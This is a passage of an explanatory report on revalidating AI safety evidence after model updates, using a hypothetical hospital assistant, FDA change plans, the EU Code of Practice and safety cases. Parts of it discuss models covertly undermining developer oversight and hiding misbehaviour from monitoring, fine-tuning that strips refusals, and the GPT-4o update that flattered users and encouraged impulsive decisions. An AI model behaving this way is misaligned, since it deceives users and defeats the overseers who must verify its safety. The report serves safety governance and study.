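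The AAV decision shows that a company can explain its reasoning better without much effort. OpenAI published the rule, the two new scores, their thresholds and the old AAV score, so readers can repeat the deduction or challenge the majority rule. The same information about self-improvement would have taken only a few lines and let readers judge whether that risk was reasonable.

### A record for a reused result

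The hospital has little reason to reuse results for most of its requirements, because its tests are cheap to run. For R4, which bans help with weapons, none of the five reasons for reusing results applies. The hospital trained the model further after the developer tested it, and that training may have weakened the model's refusals. The hospital also has no stricter safeguard to fall back on, so a bad result could change its decision.

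A slow test with people is a better candidate. Suppose the hospital had 60 patients read the current assistant's answers and explain them back, to check that the grader model's scores for R5 (plain language) reflect what patients understand. Repeating this after every update would take weeks. If the hospital carries the result over, the record should make the bet visible:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
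| Result reused | 56 of 60 patients explained the answers correctly, 20 September |
| Model tested | Digest 7c1e… |
| Model it now supports | Digest b904… |
| Reason for reuse | The new training examples use the same style and length of answer |
| What would show the reason is wrong | The mean grader score falls by more than 0.1 on 400 answers |
| Result of that check | Not yet run |
| When reuse ends | A failed check, a new base model, or 20 September next year |
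| Approved by | Head of patient information |

Until staff run the check, the patients' answers are evidence about the old assistant only.

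## Rules that settle in advance what must be retested

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when an old result is good enough. US and EU regulators limit that freedom in different ways. Before retraining a model, a US medical device maker can agree with its regulator on which changes it may make and which tests each change must pass. In the EU, a developer of the most advanced models has fewer duties for a new model if it is similar enough to one the developer has already assessed.

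### The change control plan for medical devices

A US manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that improves by retraining, that could mean an application for every new checkpoint. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can choose to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

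The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's edition of December 2024, which describes them as follows:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will get the same update.
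2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance evaluation with its pass criteria, and the update procedure, including how users will learn of the change.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

The FDA recommends that the manufacturer link every planned change to a specific performance test and show the links in a traceability table. In a plan that follows this advice, the trace link from change to test exists before the new model does. If a company sold the hospital's assistant as a medical device, part of its table might look like this invented one:

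| | Change 1: retrain on revised clinical guidelines | Change 2: store the weights in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples approved by two clinicians, with no test questions or rewordings of them | No new data |
| Retraining | Start from the authorised checkpoint and keep its training settings | None |
| Tests and pass criteria | R1: at most 3 errors in 400 dosage questions. R2: no missed referral in 300 emergencies | The same, and a pharmacist approves every dosage answer that has changed |
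| Update procedure | One clinic for two weeks, then all of them, with a notice listing the new doses | All clinics at once, with a new version number |

If the retrained checkpoint makes two dosage errors and misses no emergencies, the company can proceed to the first clinic without asking the FDA. It keeps the results in its own quality records.

The FDA also wants test data that is independent of the training data and generally comes from different sites. A manufacturer that trained the assistant on messages from one hospital would therefore usually need to test it on messages from other hospitals.

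### What a plan can cover

The FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan: better performance from retraining on new data of the same type, new inputs or compatible equipment, and use in a particular group within the original patient population. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could cover new doses for the assistant but not a new role diagnosing cancer.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes a hypothetical imaging system that is packaged with an imaging drug and highlights possible cancers in real time. The plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers the system catches) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The retrained model processes images 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer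 can release it and file the results.

Next, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dosing schedule for the drug. The plan doesn't mention this, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application.

The example omits the most important number, the largest loss of accuracy that would still count as equivalent. The manufacturer proposes that margin, and the FDA reviews it with the rest of the plan.

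A plan for a language model would also have little precedent in the guidance. An FDA panellist at the webinar confirmed that the guidance applies to generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it, and advised manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency first.

### When the retrained model fails

If the retrained assistant makes five dosage errors when the plan permits three, it fails the pass criteria, which the FDA gives as an example of a deviation from the plan. The manufacturer can't release that checkpoint under the plan and would probably need a new application to release it at all. If the manufacturer sold the device anyway, it would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could ask a court to stop sales or seize the stock.

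The manufacturer can leave the authorised version in use instead of making a planned change, and the FDA doesn't count that as a deviation. But an assistant that still gives last year's doses may not be safe either, so the update procedure should cover this case, for instance by sending dosage questions to a pharmacist until a new checkpoint passes.

The manufacturer can't relax the criteria to make the failed checkpoint pass, because changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application too. It might instead keep retraining until a checkpoint passes. If each attempt had a 20% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of producing at least one pass. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test questions for each.

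Small losses could also build up over several updates. The FDA deals with this by having the manufacturer's impact assessment compare each changed version with the device as it was before any planned change, not with the latest release. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its own device is equivalent must also compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

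### When a developer must update its report to the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*. Providers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. It lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

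A company that signs must write a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

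The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the company named has come about.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
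- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the original tests were a poor guide to real use, or testing methods have materially improved.

Under the last of these, a report can go out of date even though nobody has touched the model.

If the company changed the model deliberately, say by fine-tuning, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed model. The Code lets the company carry over evidence from earlier work that is "still appropriate" instead of repeating that work. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified.

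The AI Office receives these reports, but the company doesn't need its approval for a release. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report with the main justification and the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

### What makes a model "similarly safe or safer"

A company judges this for one risk at a time, so a new model could qualify for cyberattacks and not for biological weapons. It starts by choosing a reference model, which must meet all of these conditions:

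1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or the company has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it presumes this only if the company has everything it would need to do a full assessment, including the weights.
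3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. Again, all the conditions must hold:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
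3. There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The company must allow a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

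A model that qualifies excuses the company from several duties:

- having independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk;
- giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release for that risk;
- updating the Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk;
- publishing a summary of the Model Report.

The company still has to evaluate the model itself, write a Model Report and explain in it how the two models meet the conditions.

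On capability, the Code is stricter than a company's own trigger, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.1 show. The model solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the gain was far too small to require a comprehensive assessment. Under the Code's second condition, the company would have to argue that the gain was within the margin of error or too minor to matter.

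But 35 challenges are too few to settle the question. If the two models had equal scores but differed on 10% of the challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The Code doesn't quantify "negligible", so the outcome depends heavily on how large a test the company chooses.

The condition on known differences is too easy to meet, because a company that hasn't tested whether its fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests doesn't know of any difference in its refusals. The AI Office could answer that published research, such as the work of Qi and colleagues, gives every company reasonable grounds to expect a difference. Under that reading, a company would have to test refusals before claiming that the models were similar.

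It is also unclear whether small increases can add up from one model to the next. Samwald and colleagues refer to the skipped duties as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model released with exemptions can't become the reference for the next one. If so, every later model must stay close to one that had a full assessment or was on sale before July 2025. The text doesn't state this outright, and a company might read it differently.

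### When a customer fine-tunes someone else's model

The hospital didn't develop its base model, but fine-tuning could make it responsible for the modified one. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the hospital becomes the provider of the modified model if fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the hospital can't find out how much computation trained the original, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for a less advanced general-purpose model.

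The hospital's fine-tuning is far below this threshold. When all the weights are trained, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, the hospital would have to fine-tune it on more than five trillion to cross the threshold. A few thousand questions, repeated several times, might come to ten million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount.

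The threshold separates minor customers from companies that in effect build a new model, but it is a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama-2's refusals with training that also fell far below the threshold.

The developer keeps some of the responsibility. Under the Code, the developer's safeguards must be robust enough for the way it distributes the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they may have to withstand. Where its safety case relies on those safeguards, the developer must also test them under that kind of pressure. Those tests would give the hospital a better starting point for R4 (no help with weapons) than the system card alone, but they wouldn't cover the hospital's own checkpoint. The rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to test that checkpoint, so the hospital has to do it on its own initiative.

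A separate part of the AI Act covers *high-risk systems*, meaning finished products in sensitive uses. These include systems that triage emergency patients, so the assistant's emergency referrals might bring it within these rules. Before putting a high-risk system into service, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

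This definition gives the hospital a reason to plan retraining in advance, as a US manufacturer would. If the hospital's first assessment described the yearly retraining on new guidelines, including the tests and pass marks, a retraining that followed the description would not count as a substantial modification. An unplanned retraining that made the assistant less accurate could count as one. Another company that substantially modified the hospital's system would become its provider and take over the duty to show evidence that the system complies.

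### What is in force in December 2026

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of the companies involved.

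The amendments did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, gives the dates from which the AI Office can enforce them. ComplexDiscovery reported after the final vote that the Office's full enforcement role would still begin in August 2026.

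| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US change control plans | Available since December 2022. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan has to follow it. |
| EU duties for general-purpose models released since August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| The same duties for older models | In force, but enforceable only from August 2, 2027 |
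| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way. |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including substantial modification | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Apply from August 2, 2028 |

The hospital therefore has no duty under the high-risk rules to reassess its assistant after this winter's fine-tuning, although medical-device law may impose other duties. Under the AI Act as first passed, a high-risk system already in service when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Retraining a system after that date could count as such a change and bring it under the rules.

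### One update under both designs

Suppose one company develops the base model, sells the assistant in both markets and fine-tunes it on the new guidelines. The company has an FDA plan and has signed the Code.

| | FDA plan | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before training | The permitted change, its tests and their pass marks | Levels of risk the company will accept, and conditions that would undermine the last report |
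| Decided after training | Whether the results meet the pass marks | Whether the new model is similar enough to the reference model |
| Baseline | The device as the FDA authorised it | A reference model that the company chooses |
| A missed emergency referral | Found, if the plan includes R2's test | Outside the four compulsory risks |
| Help with weapons | Found only if the plan includes a test for it | Found if the company tests refusals as well as capability |
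| Odd behaviour outside medicine | Probably missed before release | Possibly found, because the Code requires open-ended testing |

The plan protects against a company deciding what counts as a pass after it has seen the results. But the tests are limited by what the company foresaw when it wrote them. A plan from 2024 would probably have had no test for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. The company can always run extra tests, but replacing a poor test in the plan generally takes another application, which discourages improvement.

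Under the Code, a new kind of failure can undermine an existing report, and the company must consider any reasonable ground for concern, even one it did not foresee. But the company makes that judgement when the model is finished and a release date may be near. It can also choose the reference model and many of the benchmarks. Because the Code deals with large-scale harm, a model could give wrong doses to every patient and still count as similarly safe.

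Developers object to the cost and delay. At the FDA webinar, two participants asked whether they could add a plan to a device the agency had already cleared, and the panel replied that this would require a new application. Others, commenting on the draft guidance, wanted plans to cover more types of change. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

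Time is also a practical problem under the Code. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but OpenAI published safety documents for its GPT-6 models much more often than once every 20 business days. A company publishing that often has to run assessments in parallel or reuse a lot of earlier evidence.

Advocates of stricter rules could object that both designs leave the company to assess its own work. The FDA reviews the plan, but it doesn't check each retrained model before release. If the manufacturer later applies for some other change, the agency will want a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review them again.

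The same objection is more serious for the Code. A developer that finds two models similar is excused from using outside evaluators, who are the people best placed to show that the models are less alike than the developer believes. The Code could close this gap and keep most of the saving by having an outsider run just the short comparison between the two models. A manufacturer with an FDA plan, by contrast, has little room for interpretation once the results are in, because anyone comparing five errors with three would reach the same conclusion.

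The hospital can borrow from both before its own update. It should write down the pass marks for R1, R2, R4 and R5 before training starts, and have someone outside the project approve them. After training, a person who didn't work on the model should spend a day looking for differences that none of those tests would catch.

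## Revising the safety argument and deciding on release

Someone at the hospital now has to decide whether the new test results justify giving the fine-tuned assistant to patients. Safety engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two.

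### How a changed result moves up the argument

The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer its patients' written questions. It depends on narrower claims:

- Patients don't come to harm by following its answers (R1 on dosage, R2 on emergency referrals and R5 on plain language).
- Nobody can use it to read another patient's record (R3).
- It gives no help with weapons (R4).

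R5 belongs with the first claim because a correct dose can still harm a patient who misreads it. Losing any one of these undermines the main claim.

When a result changes or lapses, staff can work upwards from it:

1. List every claim that cites the result.
2. Decide whether the new facts show that the claim is false or only remove a reason for believing it.
3. Look for other support, and find out whether it depends on the same result or assumption.
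4. If too little support is left, mark the claim unresolved and repeat the steps for the claim above it.

For the second step, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) borrow a distinction from logic in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, and an *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt it. Six wrong doses rebut the claim that the new model meets R1. The change of weights undercuts the claim that it meets R4, because although nobody has seen the fine-tuned model help with weapons, nobody has tested whether it would. The hospital can address the doubt about R4 by running a test, but for R1 it has to change the system or give up the claim.

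The third step is easy to get wrong. If a pharmacist checks every dose before the patient sees it, the first claim has support besides R1's score. But if the pharmacist uses the same dosage list as the test, a misprint in the list would make both the pharmacist and the test accept a wrong dose.

A real argument has the same weakness on a larger scale. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. In *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong commentator considers this the most important claim, because several others rest on the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. That inference is sound only if Anthropic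 would have noticed any misbehaviour.

Anthropic saw no severe and pervasive misalignment in earlier models that it trained in similar ways, which supports Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely. According to the commentator, this support depends on Claim 1, although it appears separate. If a new model turned out to be good at hiding its actions, Anthropic would lose both Claim 1 and this support for Claim 3.

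Claim 5 includes a different kind of chain. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would probably be monitored, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one and then probably prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, all four would hold only 66% of the time. An update that makes any step less likely to hold weakens the conclusion.

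### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Bloomfield and colleagues use *side claims* to justify each step from evidence to conclusion. They often omit these from their own diagrams to save space, but say that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. One of their standard steps, *substitution*, replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. Applying evidence from an old model to a new one always involves this step, and the side claim is that the two models are equivalent in the way that matters. A safety case that cites an old result without naming the model it came from makes this substitution without stating it.

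Anthropic recently found that it had wrongly assumed its biological-weapons filters were on. Constantin reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Even if every test of how well the filters recognise dangerous requests was accurate, the filters gave no protection there, because those results apply only when the filters are on. Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

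The hospital makes assumptions of this kind too. For example, R2's test counts a referral as a success, which assumes that somebody answers the emergency line at night. Retraining doesn't affect whether anyone answers, but the review after retraining may be the only time anyone questions this assumption.

### Safety cases that change with the system

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* called for further research on when and how developers should update a safety case after release. Later that year, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a management system in which software helps people revise the argument. Checkable safety arguments link claims to the state of the AI system, so that the software can flag a claim when the facts it depends on change. Safety performance indicators are live measurements with set limits, such as the share of harmful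 requests that a model refuses. The researchers demonstrated the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

The idea extends the suspect link by flagging the safety claim as well as the test. But the software will miss an update if nobody has linked the claim to the weights.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and drew up reusable templates. One is for updates, and its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The support consists of:

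- a formal procedure for making the change and undoing it;
- a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version;
- indicators that stay within limits declared in advance;
- a record that someone revalidated and approved the revised case.

The hospital should replace the second item with its margin for each requirement, because finding no significant decline proves little. Lee and colleagues do ask for a margin in another template, for systems whose answers have no agreed standard of correctness.

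They tried out only that other template, in a case study where an AI system replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans. The study shows that people can fill in a template of this type, but it involved no model update, so the template for updates remains untested.

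Lee and colleagues list several unsolved problems. A live system can produce more evidence than people can review, revising an argument automatically is computationally hard, and there are no common standards or reliable tools for this. Language models can draft parts of a safety case, but they struggle to be accurate and provide traceable evidence without human review. A hospital with five requirements would avoid most of these difficulties by using a spreadsheet and meeting for an afternoon after each update, but this would not work for a company that releases a model every few weeks.

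### Why arguments from inability expire

An *inability argument* concludes that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, even if someone tries to make it. Such arguments are attractive because they don't depend on the model's good behaviour or on any safeguard. They can carry over to a weaker model, as they did between OpenAI's models, but not to a stronger one.

Anthropic acknowledged this limit in the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which assessed the danger that its models might sabotage its work. The company listed conditions under which the argument would also cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low, citing their limited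 capabilities.

A year later, METR's reviewers gave much the same reason for models that were far more capable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They based this fairly brief review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If Anthropic now trains a successor that is better at long tasks and at concealment, the main reason for calling the risk low will no longer hold, even if the safeguards are unchanged and every old result is still true.

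An inability argument can also fail while its conclusion is still true, because the tests become too easy to prove it. Anthropic's assessments of whether its models could automate research show this happening during 2026:

- In February, most of the tests of autonomous work were saturated, and the argument about Claude Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.
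- In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, using trends and some information from Anthropic as well as the tests.
- In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the reason, that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".
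- In November, after a review with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These judgements may all have been correct, but the evidence moved from failed tasks towards surveys, trends and expert opinion, which are harder for an outsider to check and to repeat for the next model.

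Anthropic's Claim 1, which supports many of the others, is largely an inability claim, so a more capable model could overturn it. The company acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A developer that relies on inability should therefore state the level of ability at which the argument would no longer hold, and have a replacement ready before training a model that might reach that level. The replacement might be monitoring, restricted access or evidence that the model behaves well. Each takes time to build and test, and evidence of good behaviour is tied to a particular set of weights.

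### The hospital's five links

The staff have finished their tests and can settle each link. The results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Link | What the staff did | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, dosage | Reran the test against the November list | 394 of 400 match, and the rule allows three errors | Fails. Dosage questions go to the old model or a pharmacist |
| R2, emergencies | Tested both models on 300 emergencies in patients' own words | No missed referrals | Passes, for a claim of fewer than 1% missed |
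| R3, patient records | Compared the access control's digest and the form of the requests it receives | Both unchanged | Old result carries over, because access control doesn't depend on the weights |
| R4, weapons | Checked which model the developer had tested | The base model, before fine-tuning | Reopened. No patient uses the new model until it passes a test |
| R5, plain language | Had the new version of the grader score 400 answers from each model | Old model 4.20, new model 4.19 | Passes. These scores replace the old 4.4 |

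R1 needs the most care. The old model can't simply take over, because it still gives the old doses. The staff send a pharmacist all questions about drugs whose dose has changed and about the few drugs that the old model got wrong in the test. They then write 150 new questions about the remaining drugs, and the old model answers all of them correctly.

This arrangement needs a router, a small program that recognises dosage questions, and the router changes the other links. A message about a child who has swallowed too many tablets may now go to the old model, so the staff had to run R2's test on both models. The router also sits between the patient and the record lookup, so the staff had to install it before checking R3's interface.

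The router will miss some dosage questions. If it misses 2% of them, and the new model gets 10% of those wrong, then 0.2% of dosage answers will be wrong for this reason, or two a day if there are 1,000 dosage questions. The true figure could be higher, because oddly worded messages may confuse both the router and the model.

At this point the hospital could reasonably reject the update, since the purpose of the fine-tuning was to teach the model the new doses. The argument for going ahead is that the new model did significantly better on the past messages that weren't about dosage. The staff have to weigh that gain against the trouble of running two models.

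### The record a reviewer signs

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed release | Digest b904… for general questions, digest 7c1e… for dosage questions, router version 1.0 |
| Claim | Safe enough to answer written questions from the hospital's patients and their parents |
| Reason for the update | Revised guidelines, training data version 1.3 |
| Links | R1: b904… fails, 7c1e… passes for unchanged doses. R2 and R5: pass. R3: carried over. R4: open |
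| Assumptions | The router finds at least 98% of dosage questions. A pharmacist is on duty whenever the assistant is. Somebody answers the emergency line at all hours |
| Disagreement | One nurse thinks the 300 emergencies include too few strokes |
| Decision | Trial with staff only. First clinic once R4 has passed |
| Return to | 7c1e… for all questions, with system prompt version 8, serving software 4.2 and the pharmacist for changed doses |
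| Ends | When any item above changes, or on 1 June |
| Signed | Head of clinical safety, who did not work on the model |

The signature should mean that the reviewer checked something personally. Computing the digest of the weights on the live server takes minutes and shows whether the hospital is about to release the model it tested. Reading 20 of R2's answers would show whether a worried parent could follow the "referrals".

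The field for disagreement records doubts that no test result supports. If the assistant later misses a stroke, the hospital will know that somebody had raised the possibility, and the next update can start with a better set of emergency test cases.

### Releasing in stages

Once R4 passes, the hospital can release the new model to one clinic, then to half of them, then to all. Each stage limits how many patients an unnoticed fault can affect. It also provides evidence, though less than people tend to expect. Suppose the first clinic gets 200 messages a day, four of which describe emergencies, and the model fails to refer 1% of emergencies. In two weeks it would see 56 emergencies, and there would be a 57% chance that it referred them all.

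Large developers can look for rarer faults because they have far more conversations to search. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its use on about 1.3 million conversations. The method could measure rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages. The first clinic would take nearly three years to receive that many messages.

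Monitoring is more useful when each signal is tied to a named requirement, because staff can then use an alarm to identify which link to mark as suspect.

| Link | What the staff watch | What makes the link suspect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A pharmacist rereads 50 dosage answers a week | Any wrong dose, or any edit to the dosage list | Send all dosage questions to the pharmacist |
| R2 | Emergency staff compare arrivals with messages from the previous day | One missed referral | Return to the old model that day |
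| R3 | The access control's log | A new form of request, or a change to the router | Repeat the 100 forged requests |
| R4 | Conversations that mention weapons | Any helpful answer, or a newly published way round refusals | Switch on the output filter and retest |
| R5 | The share of patients who ask what an answer means | More than 70 in 1,000, or a new version of the grader | Rescore both models |

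Some of these triggers are changes somebody made, which a requirements tool can detect, and others are observations of patients, which people have to report. The numerical limit for R5 is a compromise. If 50 in 1,000 patients normally ask for an explanation each week, a limit of 57 would raise a false alarm about one week in six, and staff would soon ignore it. A limit of 70 would raise a false alarm less than once a year, but would miss a small decline.

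Rolling back is quick only if the hospital has kept everything that ran with the old model. The old model is still in service for dosage questions, so staff can send the other questions back to it within minutes. If the prompt, tools and graders are also the same as before, the old results become valid again, except those for R1, because the dosage list will not revert to its March version.

### An update that passed its tests

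In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

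Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

The link between a requirement and a test failed. OpenAI's published specification already required its models not to be sycophantic, but nothing in the release process measured sycophancy. Tracing each requirement in the specification forward to a test would have exposed the gap, whereas repeating every existing test would not have helped.

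The user approval that persuaded OpenAI in the trials was also poor evidence that the model was honest with users. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so approval in the trials was close to what the training had rewarded, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI believes this new reward weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

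The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but it didn't count as a failure of any measured requirement. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.
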